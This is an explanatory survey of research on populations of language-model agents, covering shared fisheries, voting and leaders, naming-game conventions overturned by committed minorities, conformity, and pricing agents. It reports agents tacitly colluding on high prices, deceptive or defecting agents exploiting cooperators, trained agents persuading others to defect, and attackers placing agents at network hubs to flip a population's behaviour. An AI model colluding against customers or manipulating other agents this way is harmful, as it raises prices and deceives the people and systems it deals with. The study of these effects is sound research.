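GPT-4o Mini's agents cut their catches once the others had explained the problem, but the first conversation comes after the first harvest. If two agents take 20 tons and three take 10, the lake starts the second month at 60 tons, and each agent then has to take 6 tons or less. One of the three runs with this mix recovered, while the others collapsed in the third and fourth months. The tipping point also depends on which model the restrained agents use. When they were four GPT-4 Turbo agents instead of DeepSeek-V3 agents, a single GPT-4o Mini agent was enough to collapse the lake after 3.7 months on average.

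Deliberately uncooperative agents do similar damage. In *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025), cooperative agents kept GovSim going for all 12 rounds, while various uncooperative strategies caused collapse within one to seven rounds.

The scenario can matter as much as the hint. Curvo and colleagues turned the fishery into a shared house where agents have to clear away trash, which is a burden on whoever does it. They say the mathematics is the same, but eight of eleven models kept the house liveable for 12 months in every run, compared with three of the same eleven in the fishery. The agents discussed taking turns, which they never did when fishing. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models had picked up the human habit of sharing chores. Translating the instructions into Japanese, by contrast, made almost no difference.

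### Villagers with altruistic or selfish beliefs

GovSim's agents know the formulas for how the fish stock grows and what they earn from a catch. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) worried that models could then retrieve a familiar solution from their training instead of working one out. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, they hid these formulas, so agents have to learn from what happens to themselves and others.

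Ten villagers share a lake that can hold K = 300 fish. Each round, a villager chooses an effort between 0 and 1 and catches α × effort × R fish, where R is the current stock and α is the efficiency of fishing. If R⁺ fish remain after everyone has fished, the stock in the next round is

R⁺ + r × R⁺ × (1 − R⁺/K).

The growth rate r is 0.2 in the harsh environment and 0.6 in the rich one. The lake produces the most new fish when it is half full, at 150 fish. At that level, the rich lake produces 45 new fish a round, or 4.5 per villager, and the harsh lake produces 15, or 1.5 per villager.

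Because the catch is a share of the stock, constant effort takes fewer fish as the stock shrinks, but it can still wipe them out. When few fish are left, they multiply by about 1 + r each round, so the stock can recover only if the villagers leave more than 1/(1 + r) of it. They can take up to 37.5% of the fish in the rich lake each round without driving the stock towards zero, but only about 17% in the harsh one.

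Each villager also must eat a fixed amount every round and dies if its savings fall below zero. A run ends when the lake collapses or the first villager starves. The published parameters do not include how much a villager eats. If each villager eats more than 1.5 fish a round, the harsh lake cannot feed ten villagers indefinitely, whatever they believe.

Gupta and colleagues gave each villager a starting belief, drawn at random from eight altruistic or eight selfish sentences. One altruistic belief was "Preserve the lake for future generations" and one selfish belief was "Take as much as you can before others do". Populations began all altruistic, all selfish or half and half.

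In every round, the villagers fish, and each may then punish one other villager by reducing that villager's savings. The prompt mentions a cost to the punisher, but the parameter list sets it at zero. Each villager sees the others' efforts and total payoffs, rewrites its own belief and proposes a one-sentence policy. All ten vote on the proposals, and the winning policy appears in everyone's prompt in the next round. Nothing in the simulation enforces the policy, so the villagers decide what counts as a violation and whether to punish it.

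### How much did the starting beliefs matter?

Gupta and colleagues tested seven models, with ten runs for each combination of model, starting mix and environment. They then divided the variance in survival time (how widely it differed between runs) among its possible sources. Even a factor with no effect accounts for some variance by chance, and the last column shows how much to expect with 210 runs per environment.

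| Source of variance | Harsh | Rich | Expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 6% | 28% | 3% |
| Starting beliefs | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Interaction of the two | 11% | 4% | 6% |
| Differences between runs with identical settings | about 80% | about 65% | 90% |

Starting beliefs had little effect on average. In the harsh environment they explained 2% of the variance, which was not statistically significant. In the rich environment, the choice of model explained more than ten times as much variance as starting beliefs did. But most of the variance came from random sampling between otherwise identical runs, so ten runs per condition leave a lot of uncertainty about any particular model.

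In the harsh environment, the effect of starting beliefs depended on the model, as the 11% interaction shows. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o survived longer when they started with altruistic beliefs, while the smaller models overfished and collapsed early whatever their starting beliefs. The 2% effect is an average over both groups, so starting beliefs may still matter to a designer who uses one of the larger models in a harsh environment.

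In the rich environment, some of the smaller models survived longer when they started with selfish beliefs, because their altruistic villagers caught too little and starved even though the lake had enough fish. Beliefs such as "Fish only what you need to feed your family" are sensible when fish are scarce, but here they could lead to too much restraint. The first death ends the run, so one villager who catches too little can end it for all ten. If each villager had an independent 5% chance of starving, about 40% of runs would end in starvation.

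Survival time therefore reflects two opposite failures, so a longer run doesn't necessarily mean more cooperation. The villagers' beliefs were also slow to change. Gupta and colleagues first tested their fishery with simple rule-following agents that directly copied successful strategies, and mixed populations of these agents did best in the rich environment. The language models instead each rewrote their own sentence and tended to stay close to their starting beliefs, so mixed populations of them had no consistent advantage.

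The policies they voted on also changed, at different speeds. In the published examples from the rich environment, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o both began by proposing full effort from everyone, apparently believing the lake could sustain it. DeepSeek-R1 was down to an effort of 0.6 by round 10, while GPT-4o didn't reach that level until round 30. DeepSeek-R1's populations often lasted the full 50 rounds, especially from selfish starts, while GPT-4o's and Claude Sonnet 4's typically lasted around 30 whatever their starting beliefs.

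Gupta and colleagues stopped every run at 50 rounds, partly to save money and partly because most populations in their early tests had collapsed by then. A population that would have collapsed in round 51 gets the same score as one that could have lasted indefinitely. The cap hides differences among the most successful populations, so DeepSeek-R1's lead over the other models may be larger than measured. It could also hide an effect of starting beliefs on DeepSeek-R1.

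### Voting without watching the neighbours

Gupta and colleagues tested which parts of the system helped by switching off voting, learning from peers or both in runs with DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. Each row below pools the three models, all three starting mixes and both environments, for 180 runs in total.

| What the villagers could do | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Vote, but not learn from peers | 27.1 |
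| Vote and learn from peers | about 23 |
| Learn from peers, but not vote | 17.6 |
| Neither | 16.2 |

The second row is a calculation from the published average of 21.0 for all four conditions together.

Voting alone added about 11 rounds. Across selfish, altruistic and mixed starts, populations that could vote but not learn from peers averaged 27.1 rounds, against 16.2 for populations that could do neither. The vote-only populations that started with selfish beliefs averaged 38.2 rounds, but comparing that figure with 16.2 would roughly double the apparent benefit of voting, because the 16.2 also includes altruistic and mixed starts.

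The other 11 rounds come from looking only at selfish starts. With voting alone, the altruistic and mixed populations must have averaged about 21.5 rounds, far below the selfish ones. So starting beliefs seem to matter much more in this version of the game than in the full one, where they explained 2% of the variance. Perhaps selfish beliefs kept villagers from starving while the voted policy kept them from emptying the lake. Seeing which neighbours were rich may have upset this balance, because the richest villagers early on are likely to be those who overfish. That would be the same problem users create when they copy the most profitable assistants.

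The average of 38.2 is also hard to interpret because runs were capped at 50 rounds. Most of these populations may have collapsed around round 38, or two thirds may have reached round 50 while the rest collapsed around round 15. In the second case, voting would have helped most populations much more than the average suggests.

Voting helped some models more than others. With voting alone, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B averaged 32.3 rounds, while GPT-4o averaged only 16.7, about what the three models averaged with neither mechanism. Gupta and colleagues attribute the gap to DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B being reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. But GPT-4o was the only non-reasoning model in the comparison, so the gap could equally be due to something particular to GPT-4o.

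### Elected leaders

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added leader elections to GovSim, with 8 or 20 agents and up to six rounds. Candidates proposed plans for the fishery, the other agents voted, and the winner led the discussion. Everyone could still ignore the winner's plan. Across three models, groups with elected leaders survived more than twice as long as groups without one.

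Some of this gain probably comes from cooperative instructions in the candidates' prompts. Every group with elections had four candidates, at least one of whom was told to value the group's catch, while groups without a leader had only neutral agents.

The fixed leaders show that one agent's prompt can strongly affect the whole group. In groups of eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be honest, the lake lasted 5.8 of the six rounds under a permanent leader who cared about the group, 1.1 under one who wanted to outdo the others, and 1.9 with no leader. Groups with elected leaders averaged 4.5 rounds, so elections did worse than a good permanent leader but protected the group from a bad one. Voters rarely chose competitive candidates, who often received no votes.

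### Laws that take effect

The policies in Gupta and colleagues' fishery were only written statements. In the published example, the villagers played by DeepSeek-R1 had voted by round 40 to pay part of their savings into a common fund, but the game gave them no way to make the payments. Rehm removed this limitation by having agents write their laws as short computer programs. The simulation tests each proposal, shows the agents a preview of its effects and carries it out if a majority votes for it.

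Five agents share a lake where the fish stock doubles each round, as in GovSim, but each agent needs 7 units a round to survive. When fish were plentiful, the lake lasted and nobody starved in 21 of 40 runs without laws (52.5%) and 30 of 40 runs with them (75%). The difference would be significant on its own (p = 0.035), but not after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons (p = 0.21).

Laws hardly helped when the lake's capacity shrank to 56 units. The lake could then supply 28 units a round, enough for four agents but not five. Only one of 40 groups with laws avoided starvation, and no group without laws did. The agents often proposed removing members, but across all environments they passed only 1.6% of the bills whose preview named someone to be removed.

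Starting resources made a large difference. When groups began with 100 units in a shared treasury, which they could distribute only by passing a law, 11 of 40 survived without starvation, and almost all of those 11 kept all five members. Letting the models reason at length also raised the number to 11, but every one of those groups had removed at least one member.

The form of the proposal also affected the vote. Rehm took one law from an earlier run and had agents vote on slightly different versions. They approved it 8% of the time when a member would be removed immediately and the preview named that member, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen in a later round and the preview named no one. Most agents who voted on the delayed version mentioned the removal when they explained their vote, so they had not overlooked it.

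In a separate test, Rehm asked agents to vote on their own removal from the shrinking lake, sometimes adding one sentence to the prompt. They agreed to leave 34% of the time with no addition, 91% when reminded of their duty to the community and 2.5% when told to act in their own interest. Explaining the shortage of fish, however, barely changed how they voted on removing someone else. The fishing hint in GovSim did work by supplying a fact, but mostly for models that couldn't work out the safe catch themselves.

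## Agreeing on a convention and overturning it

Gupta and colleagues' villagers voted on their shared policy, but a group can also settle on a rule without a vote or a leader, as speakers of a language do. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied how populations of language models do this and how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn the convention they reach. The agents gain nothing by cheating one another, so the study doesn't show whether a stubborn minority could establish cooperation in a social dilemma. Researchers began to test that in 2026.

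### The naming game

In the naming game, two agents each pick a name from the same list without knowing the other's pick. Ashery and colleagues used 24 agents, with ten letters as the names. At each step, two randomly drawn agents each gain 100 points if their letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Every agent sees a record of its last five encounters and aims to maximise its own points. The prompt describes a game between two players, so the agents do not know they belong to a population.

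At first most encounters fail. If agents picked evenly among ten letters, they would match one time in ten. Agents tend to keep a letter that has just matched, so each match makes that letter a little more common and gives its users a better chance of matching again. Several letters stay about equally popular for a while, and then one takes over. Reaching agreement took no more than 15 population rounds with Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and longer with the older Llama 2. If a population round has as many encounters as there are agents, as in the group's later work, 15 rounds are about 30 encounters per agent. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

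Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that agreement is trivial if agents simply repeat what worked, and that the models may have learned in training how such games end. Ashery and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). When asked, the models said they were facing a single opponent. They also recommended sticking with the first letter that matches, which would prevent general agreement because different pairs would stick with different letters. The reply makes it unlikely that the models were acting out a known ending. Still, it is not very surprising that agents come to agree when they repeat successes and adjust after failures. Prior knowledge of the game is a weaker explanation for which letter wins and how easily a minority can replace it.

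### How neutral agents develop a group preference

All letters had the same payoff, but populations settled on some far more often than others. Sometimes this was because individual agents already preferred a letter. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, most picked A before they had any memory, so their populations settled on A. But populations also favored some letters when individual agents had no preference.

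Llama 3.1 agents with an empty memory, choosing between the letters Q and M, picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. After one encounter, they repeated their letter about 99% of the time if it had matched their partner's and switched about 97% of the time if it had not. Averaged over the four possible first encounters, they chose M 48.7% of the time, which still shows no clear preference.

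A preference appeared after two encounters. Each row below compares a situation with the same situation after Q and M are swapped. An agent with no preference between the letters would have the same percentage in both columns.

| First two encounters | Last partner said M: agent chooses M | Last partner said Q: agent chooses Q |
|---|---|---|
| Failed, changed letter, failed again | 84.8% | 45.1% |
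| Matched, then failed | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Failed, changed letter, matched | 100% | 99.6% |
| Matched twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |

The agents in the first row have failed with both letters. If their last partner said M, they nearly always choose M, but if their last partner said Q, they choose Q less than half the time. If all eight situations are equally common, agents choose M 56.3% of the time, and the first row accounts for nearly four fifths of the excess over 50%.

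To see how this moves a population, suppose an agent saying Q meets one saying M. If both then switch letters, M is no more common than before. But if each had also failed to match in its previous encounter, using the opposite letter, one will now choose M with probability 0.848 and the other with probability 0.549. Together they will choose M an average of 1.4 times in their next encounters, up from 1. M then produces more matches, and agents seldom drop a letter that has just matched. All 40 Llama 3.1 populations settled on M.

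The preprint, *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), reports that among the other models, M won in all 40 populations of Llama 3, 36 of 40 of Llama 2 and 26 of 40 of Claude. If M had an even chance of winning in each population, a split at least as uneven as Claude's would occur about 8% of the time, so Claude's group preference could be due to chance. Llama 3's result is very unlikely to be chance, and its agents chose M slightly less than half the time before they had any memory.

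### Larger populations are more predictable

Calling a language model for every encounter is too slow for very large populations. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) instead recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words given each of the 1,365 possible memories of up to five encounters. Simulated agents then drew their choices from these probabilities. The researchers did this for four models and eleven pairs of socially loaded words, such as "her" and "his".

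Interaction strengthened some individual preferences, created others and reversed a few. The four models started with nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", but populations of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her", while those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his".

Luck matters less in larger populations, and above a certain size every population that reaches agreement settles on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A developer who runs several tests with 24 agents and sees them settle on different words could therefore wrongly conclude that the outcome of a large deployment is also uncertain.

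The losing word may still be stable once everyone uses it. Flint and colleagues calculated that there are two stable conventions for some models and word pairs. A large population that starts with empty memories always reaches the same one, because its starting point lies in that convention's basin of attraction.

### How many committed agents does it take?

A committed minority is a group of agents that keep to one behaviour whatever the others do. Its critical mass is the share of the population it must make up to win over everyone else. Ashery and colleagues measured this by starting with populations in which every agent remembered only one letter, then adding agents that always used the other letter.

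| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to replace M | Committed agents needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

With fewer committed agents than this, the population stayed mixed. At 67%, the committed agents are no longer a minority at all.

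An agent that compared average earnings would switch letters only when more than half its partners used the new one. Claude's agents switched when only 5 of 24 were committed to it, and their short memory may help explain why. With that many committed, about 7% of the other agents will at any moment have met committed agents in at least three of their last five encounters. The new letter looks like the majority choice to them, and if they adopt it, others will meet it more often.

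In experiments with people, Damon Centola and colleagues found a critical mass of 25%, and theoretical estimates range from 10% to 40%. Claude's 21% is close to the human figure. The range across language models is much wider, but the 2% figure comes from a different set-up that used three runs, 48 agents and a memory of three encounters instead of five. A shorter memory probably makes a convention easier to overturn.

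Some of the critical masses in the table might also be smaller in a longer experiment. For every model except Llama 3, the committed agents had 30 population rounds to succeed. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated agents that follow the local majority while committed agents move among them. In many settings, the committed minority always won if it had enough time.

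The critical masses also give an idea of how deep each convention's basin of attraction is. Ashery and colleagues distinguish a basin's width, the range of starting conditions that lead to a convention, from its pull, how strongly the population returns to the convention after a disturbance. Llama 3.1's agents abandoned Q for M without any committed agents, so agreement on Q was unstable. Llama 3's agents kept Q when left alone, but a single committed agent among 48 was enough to end it, which suggests a shallow basin. The basin for M among Llama 2's agents was very deep.

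A convention that a small minority can overturn may look as stable as one that only a large minority can overturn, because in both cases agents match in almost every encounter. It can even look more stable. Once they had agreed on M, Llama 3's agents strayed from it less often than Llama 3.1's did, yet a smaller minority could overturn their agreement. Developers would therefore have to disturb a population to find out how stable its convention is.

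### Better-placed minorities

In most real systems, some agents have many more contacts than others. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks where each could meet only its neighbours. On the most uneven network, the median critical mass was 16% when they chose the committed agents at random, 35% when they chose the least connected agents and 3% when they chose the most connected. An attacker who can choose where to place agents therefore needs far fewer than one who places them at random.

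From an empty start, the network seldom changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, reached a stronger conclusion with eight small models that exchange probability estimates about factual claims. If each exchange raises the average estimate by a small amount b, T exchanges raise it by T × b, up to the point of certainty, and the starting beliefs affect only how long that takes. Populations of four of the eight models became confident in false claims this way. In both studies the model usually determines where a population ends up, so they conflict less than their titles suggest.

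### Conformity against individual preference

Starting beliefs matter more when agents strongly follow the majority. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly picked one agent, told it what all the others thought and asked which of two opinions it supported. Nothing rewarded agreement. Let m be the share supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B. The probability that an agent chooses A was close to

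½ × [1 + tanh(β × (m + h))],

where β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, h is the model's own preference for A, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1.

A large population stops changing when m = tanh(β × (m + h)). Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1, which means every agent slightly prefers A. The tipping point is then at about 40% support for A. A population that starts below it ends with more than 95% supporting B, despite the preference for A. If h is above about 0.27, most agents end up supporting A wherever the population starts.

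When 50 Gemma 3 agents started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved towards self-identification. When only 10% supported self-identification at the start, nearly every run moved towards biological sex classification. When the options were renewable energy and fossil fuels, the agents always chose renewables.

A temporary minority can have a lasting effect when both outcomes are stable. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to the 50 in the gender example, so the stubborn agents made up 41% of the enlarged group. The population switched to the other outcome and kept it after they left. In a similar energy example, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. Because the minority in the gender example was so large, we can infer little from it about what a handful of agents could do.

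### Why a dilemma is harder to tip

In the naming game, each committed agent raises the expected payoff to everyone else of choosing the letter it always uses. A committed cooperator in a one-round social dilemma also raises the other agents' payoffs, but defecting still earns them more than cooperating.

In the shared commons of *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), a lone cooperator also earned about 2.5 points a round less than the defectors it joined. A lone deceptive agent earned about 5.4 points a round more than the three cooperative agents in its group. If users copy the assistants that earn most, they will copy the deceptive agent and not the cooperator. Committed cooperators can therefore succeed only if other agents respond to them for some reason other than their earnings.

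### Anchoring agents in a public goods game

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest counterpart to the committed-minority experiment in a real dilemma, a public goods game. Ten agents started with 10 tokens each and played ten rounds. In each round, every agent chose what share of its wealth to put in a pot, which was tripled and split equally, so a contributed token returned only 0.3 tokens to its giver. Up to two of the ten were "anchoring agents", simple programs that always contributed everything. The rest ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3.

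Without anchors, agents at first contributed about 55% of their wealth, and this share fell by roughly 3 percentage points a round. One anchor almost stopped the decline, and two turned it into a rise of about 1 point a round. These figures exclude the anchors' own contributions. Letting agents see individual contributions, instead of only the average, helped about as much as one anchor.

Hu and colleagues also asked agents to predict what the others would give. With two anchors in the group, agents underestimated the others more and gave less relative to their own predictions. The researchers interpret this as free-riding on the anchors, but the agents may not have become more selfish. If the ordinary agents give half their wealth, two anchors raise the average contribution of an agent's nine partners from 50% to 61%. An agent that mainly followed the seven ordinary partners would then appear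 more pessimistic and less generous on these measures.

After the tenth round, every agent played a single round with nine strangers and no anchors, keeping only a summary of its beliefs. Agents that had played with anchors did not give significantly more than those that had not. Which model the agents ran on mattered more. DeepSeek's agents gave about 4 of their 10 tokens, Gemini's remained generous, and GPT-4.1's gave very little unless they had come from groups with two anchors and public contributions.

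Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied with a norm without adopting it. The test does suggest that anchors leave agents with no general habit of generosity. But an agent that contributed to encourage others would also have good reason to stop in a one-round game, so the test can't show whether cooperation would have lasted in the original groups if the anchors had left.

### Seeds that argue for cooperation

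Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, removed the cooperators from a game already under way. Two teams of five played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Before each round, the members of each team argued about what to do and then decided by majority vote. The cooperators, called "seeds", were copies of Qwen3-14B that the researchers had trained on persuasive arguments for cooperation.

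One seed among four ordinary Qwen agents raised cooperation from 24.8% to 62.2% of rounds, and a team of only seeds reached 95.6%. The content of the training mattered, since five agents trained on general reasoning cooperated only 31% of the time. The seeds' arguments seem to matter too, since cooperation with one seed fell to 38% when seeds could only announce their vote. With four such seeds it was 50%, even though four votes out of five are a majority. Unless that figure also counts an opposing team without seeds, the seeds must have sometimes voted to defect, so the drop doesn't reflect only the loss of their arguments.

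Once teams were cooperating steadily, Hsing and colleagues replaced the seeds with ordinary agents. Cooperation fell from 93% to 64% in teams that lost one seed and from 100% to 82.5% in teams that lost three. Much of the effect remained, unlike in Hu and colleagues' test with strangers. The agents were still in the same game and could see the previous round's result, which gave them a reason to continue. Cooperation also lasted better in stories about a pandemic or AI safety than in an abstract version of the game.

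The evidence for a critical mass is less clear for cooperation. In a public goods game, ordinary agents' contributions rose from 58.5 with no seeds to 65.8 with one and 73.4 with four. The first seed had the largest effect, and contributions never jumped suddenly. In a simulated economy where 100 agents trade in pairs and can cheat, the results looked more like a threshold. Late in the simulation, 18% of dealings between ordinary agents ended in a completed trade with no seeds, 10% when seeds made up a fifth of the population, 30% at two fifths and 55% at half. Seeds in the public goods game can persuade all their teammates at once, while those in the economy meet one partner at a time.

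Training can also produce seeds that argue for defection. One of these cut cooperation among Llama 3.1 8B agents from 62% to 13%, whereas one cooperative seed had raised it from about 65% to 92%. Other groups have kept cooperating despite a single defector. In a contribution game from *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), four Claude agents and one Qwen agent, which defected when playing with other Qwen agents, kept cooperation at 99.5% for 20 rounds. In groups with two such defectors and no manager, both gradually reduced their contributions towards zero.

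## Price-setting agents: implied goals and cooperation that harms customers

In the games so far, cooperation benefited everyone whose payoff counted. In a market, it can harm customers. Two sellers that both keep prices high are cooperating, since each gives up the extra profit it could make by undercutting the other, but their customers pay more. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) defines collusion as AI agents cooperating "in an undesired manner". Pricing experiments also show the effect of an implied goal. Agents whose prompts ask only for long-run profit often end up charging high prices, even though the prompts don't tell them to cooperate or give them an explicit attitude.

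### Competitive, monopoly and collusive prices

Most of the experiments below use versions of the same market. Suppose two sellers each pay $1 to make a unit, and 100 potential customers arrive every round. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

100 × e^(8 − 4p₁) / (e^(8 − 4p₁) + e^(8 − 4p₂) + 1)

units. The 1 at the end stands for the option of buying nothing. The cheaper seller gets more customers but not all of them, because some prefer the other product.

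When both charge $1.47, neither can earn more by changing its price alone. This is the competitive price. A single owner of both firms would charge $1.92, the monopoly price, because it gives the highest combined profit. A collusive price is any price above the competitive one that the sellers keep up together. The table shows each seller's profit per round (the row seller's first):

| | Other seller charges $1.92 | Other seller charges $1.47 |
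|---|---|---|
| **Charges $1.92** | 34, 34 | 12, 37 |
| **Charges $1.47** | 37, 12 | 22, 22 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If sellers can choose any price, the best reply to $1.92 is about $1.66, which earns 41, a gain of 7 in the first round. If the other seller responds by charging the competitive price forever, the undercutter loses 12 in every later round. Undercutting doesn't pay if a seller's weight on profit one round later is at least 7 / (7 + 12), or roughly 0.4. So even moderately patient sellers can sustain the monopoly price if each expects the other to retaliate.

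Compared with competitive pricing, the monopoly price earns the two sellers a combined 23 more per round but costs customers 39. Those who still buy pay more, and 21 of the 94 customers who would have bought at competitive prices buy nothing.

### Two prompts that never mention collusion

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in this market for 300 rounds. Each agent was given its own cost and a record of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for up to the last 100 rounds. It was also given the plans and insights it had written in the previous round. It was not told the demand formula or that its competitor was a computer program, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

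Every prompt described long-run profit as the agent's "TOP PRIORITY". One version, the profit prompt, repeated the point by telling the agent to explore but "not take actions which undermine profitability". The other, the undercutting prompt, encouraged "possibly risky or aggressive options" for gathering data and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither prompt mentioned coordination, retaliation or price wars.

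Fish and colleagues ran each prompt 21 times and measured the last 50 rounds of each run. Under the undercutting prompt, sellers charged $1.69 on average and earned 28.6 each, which captured about half of the possible gain from colluding. Under the profit prompt, prices were much higher, in some runs above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level.

When Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more, all 20 answers under each prompt were yes, so the extra sentence in the undercutting prompt didn't give the agents new information. It probably changed which considerations they focused on. But the prompts also differ in their advice about risk and about when to settle on a price, so the experiment can't show which phrase mattered. It also doesn't test rewording that leaves the meaning unchanged.

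The same researchers found a similar effect in auctions, with 12 runs per prompt. Two bidders who valued an item equally each made an average profit of 11.5% of its value when told in the prompt that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6% when told that higher bids win more often.

When a seller with the undercutting prompt competed against one with the profit prompt, the undercutting seller charged less and earned more. But two sellers with the profit prompt earned more in total than two with the undercutting prompt. Choosing a prompt can therefore be a dilemma in itself. Users who copied the better earner would adopt the undercutting prompt, which would leave sellers as a group worse off but, in this case, help customers.

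### Do agents fear a price war?

Fish and colleagues searched the agents' written plans for signs that they feared retaliation. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents with the profit prompt. This evidence is only suggestive, because such sentences make up one in 400 and a model's stated reasons may not drive its choices.

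To test whether the sentences affect prices, the researchers went back to rounds 2 to 13 of the finished runs. They replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, deleted its insights and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by an average of 4 cents. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered prices by 4 cents. Deleting the insights can't explain changes in both directions, so the content of the plans made a difference of about 8 cents, compared with a gap of 45 cents between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about avoiding a price war therefore seem to contribute to high prices, but each trial measured only one early choice, so their effect on the final price is hard to estimate.

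In practice, the agents retaliated only mildly. In the last 200 rounds, if a competitor cut its price by 10 cents, an agent with the profit prompt typically cut its own by about 1 cent in the next round. By the same estimates, even a permanent 10-cent cut would eventually lower the agent's price by only 2 cents. Unless bigger cuts provoke a much stronger response, the agents had less retaliation to fear than their plans suggest.

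### Newer models and different training

GPT-4 is now outdated, but the basic result also holds for a newer model. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues ran the profit prompt 21 times with GPT-5.2. Prices averaged $1.79, and profits were a little less than halfway from the competitive to the monopoly level. The researchers didn't repeat the undercutting prompt, so it isn't clear whether GPT-5.2 is as sensitive to the wording as GPT-4 was.

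*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested both prompts on DeepSeek-V3.1, with 21 runs each. The profit prompt again led to higher prices, and 76% of its runs ended above the competitive price. Under the undercutting prompt, only 29% did, and the average price was below the competitive level. The choice of prompt often decided whether DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers colluded at all, while for GPT-4 it affected how much they colluded.

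Training can change an agent's goals more deeply than a prompt can. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on worked solutions to games such as the prisoner's dilemma. One version learned to maximise its own payoff, and a "moral" version also learned to consider what would happen if everyone acted as it did. Pairs of identical agents then played the pricing game, with three runs of 300 rounds for each prompt. Under the profit prompt, all the pairs charged more than the competitive price, with ordinary GPT-4o charging the most and the moral agents the least. Under the undercutting prompt, the self-interested agents' prices varied widely around the competitive level, while the moral agents often went slightly below it.

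The moral agents' low prices are good for customers, but their training goal doesn't explain them. A seller that asks which price would be best for it if both sellers charged the same will arrive at the monopoly price. Asking "what if everybody did this?" protected the fish in GovSim because everyone who depended on the lake was in the group. Among sellers, the same question favours collusion unless "everybody" includes the customers. With three runs per condition, we can't say why the moral agents priced as they did.

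### Letting a model improve the prompt

Developers increasingly use language models to improve prompts automatically. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had pairs of agents with a shared prompt compete in several simulated markets. Another language model then read the results and revised the prompt, repeating this process three times. The agents already charged more than the competitive price before any revision. Optimisation barely changed their total profit, but it made high prices steadier and the split of profits more even. After the third revision, each seller's profit was significantly closer to the monopoly level than at the start (p = 0.03). The same pattern appeared in markets not used in the optimisation.

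A company could therefore end up with a collusive prompt that no person wrote. But the shared prompt probably matters, because the optimiser was improving both competitors' instructions at once. A company that optimised only its own prompt against outside rivals would have more reason to undercut them.

### Does collusion need identical, patient sellers?

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that differences between sellers often weaken collusion. Their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and each condition had 10 runs of up to 1,000 rounds. The prompt told patient agents to put a weight of 0.95 on the next round's profit, while myopic agents put no weight on it.

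| Two sellers | Average price | Share of the way from competitive to monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 | 73% |
| Both myopic | $1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one myopic | $1.62 | 32% |
| One sees the other's prices, one doesn't | $1.58 | 23% |
| One patient, one older type of learning program | $1.58 | 24% |
| Both patient, one with a smaller model | $1.78 | 67% |

A difference in model size hardly mattered. The larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one to follow.

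Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience themselves disrupt coordination. But the mixed pair's price of $1.62 is close to $1.64, the midpoint between the prices of two patient sellers and two myopic ones. The price may have fallen because the sellers were less patient on average. Testing two sellers with the same intermediate level of patience would separate the two explanations.

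The result for unequal information fits the theory better. If the other seller notices an undercut only with probability ρ, the patience needed for collusion in the earlier example rises from 7 / (7 + 12) to 7 / (7 + 12ρ). That is about 0.54 if the seller notices half the time and 0.85 if it notices one time in ten. But the researchers didn't test two sellers that were equally poorly informed, so the lower price may be due to missing information rather than the difference between sellers.

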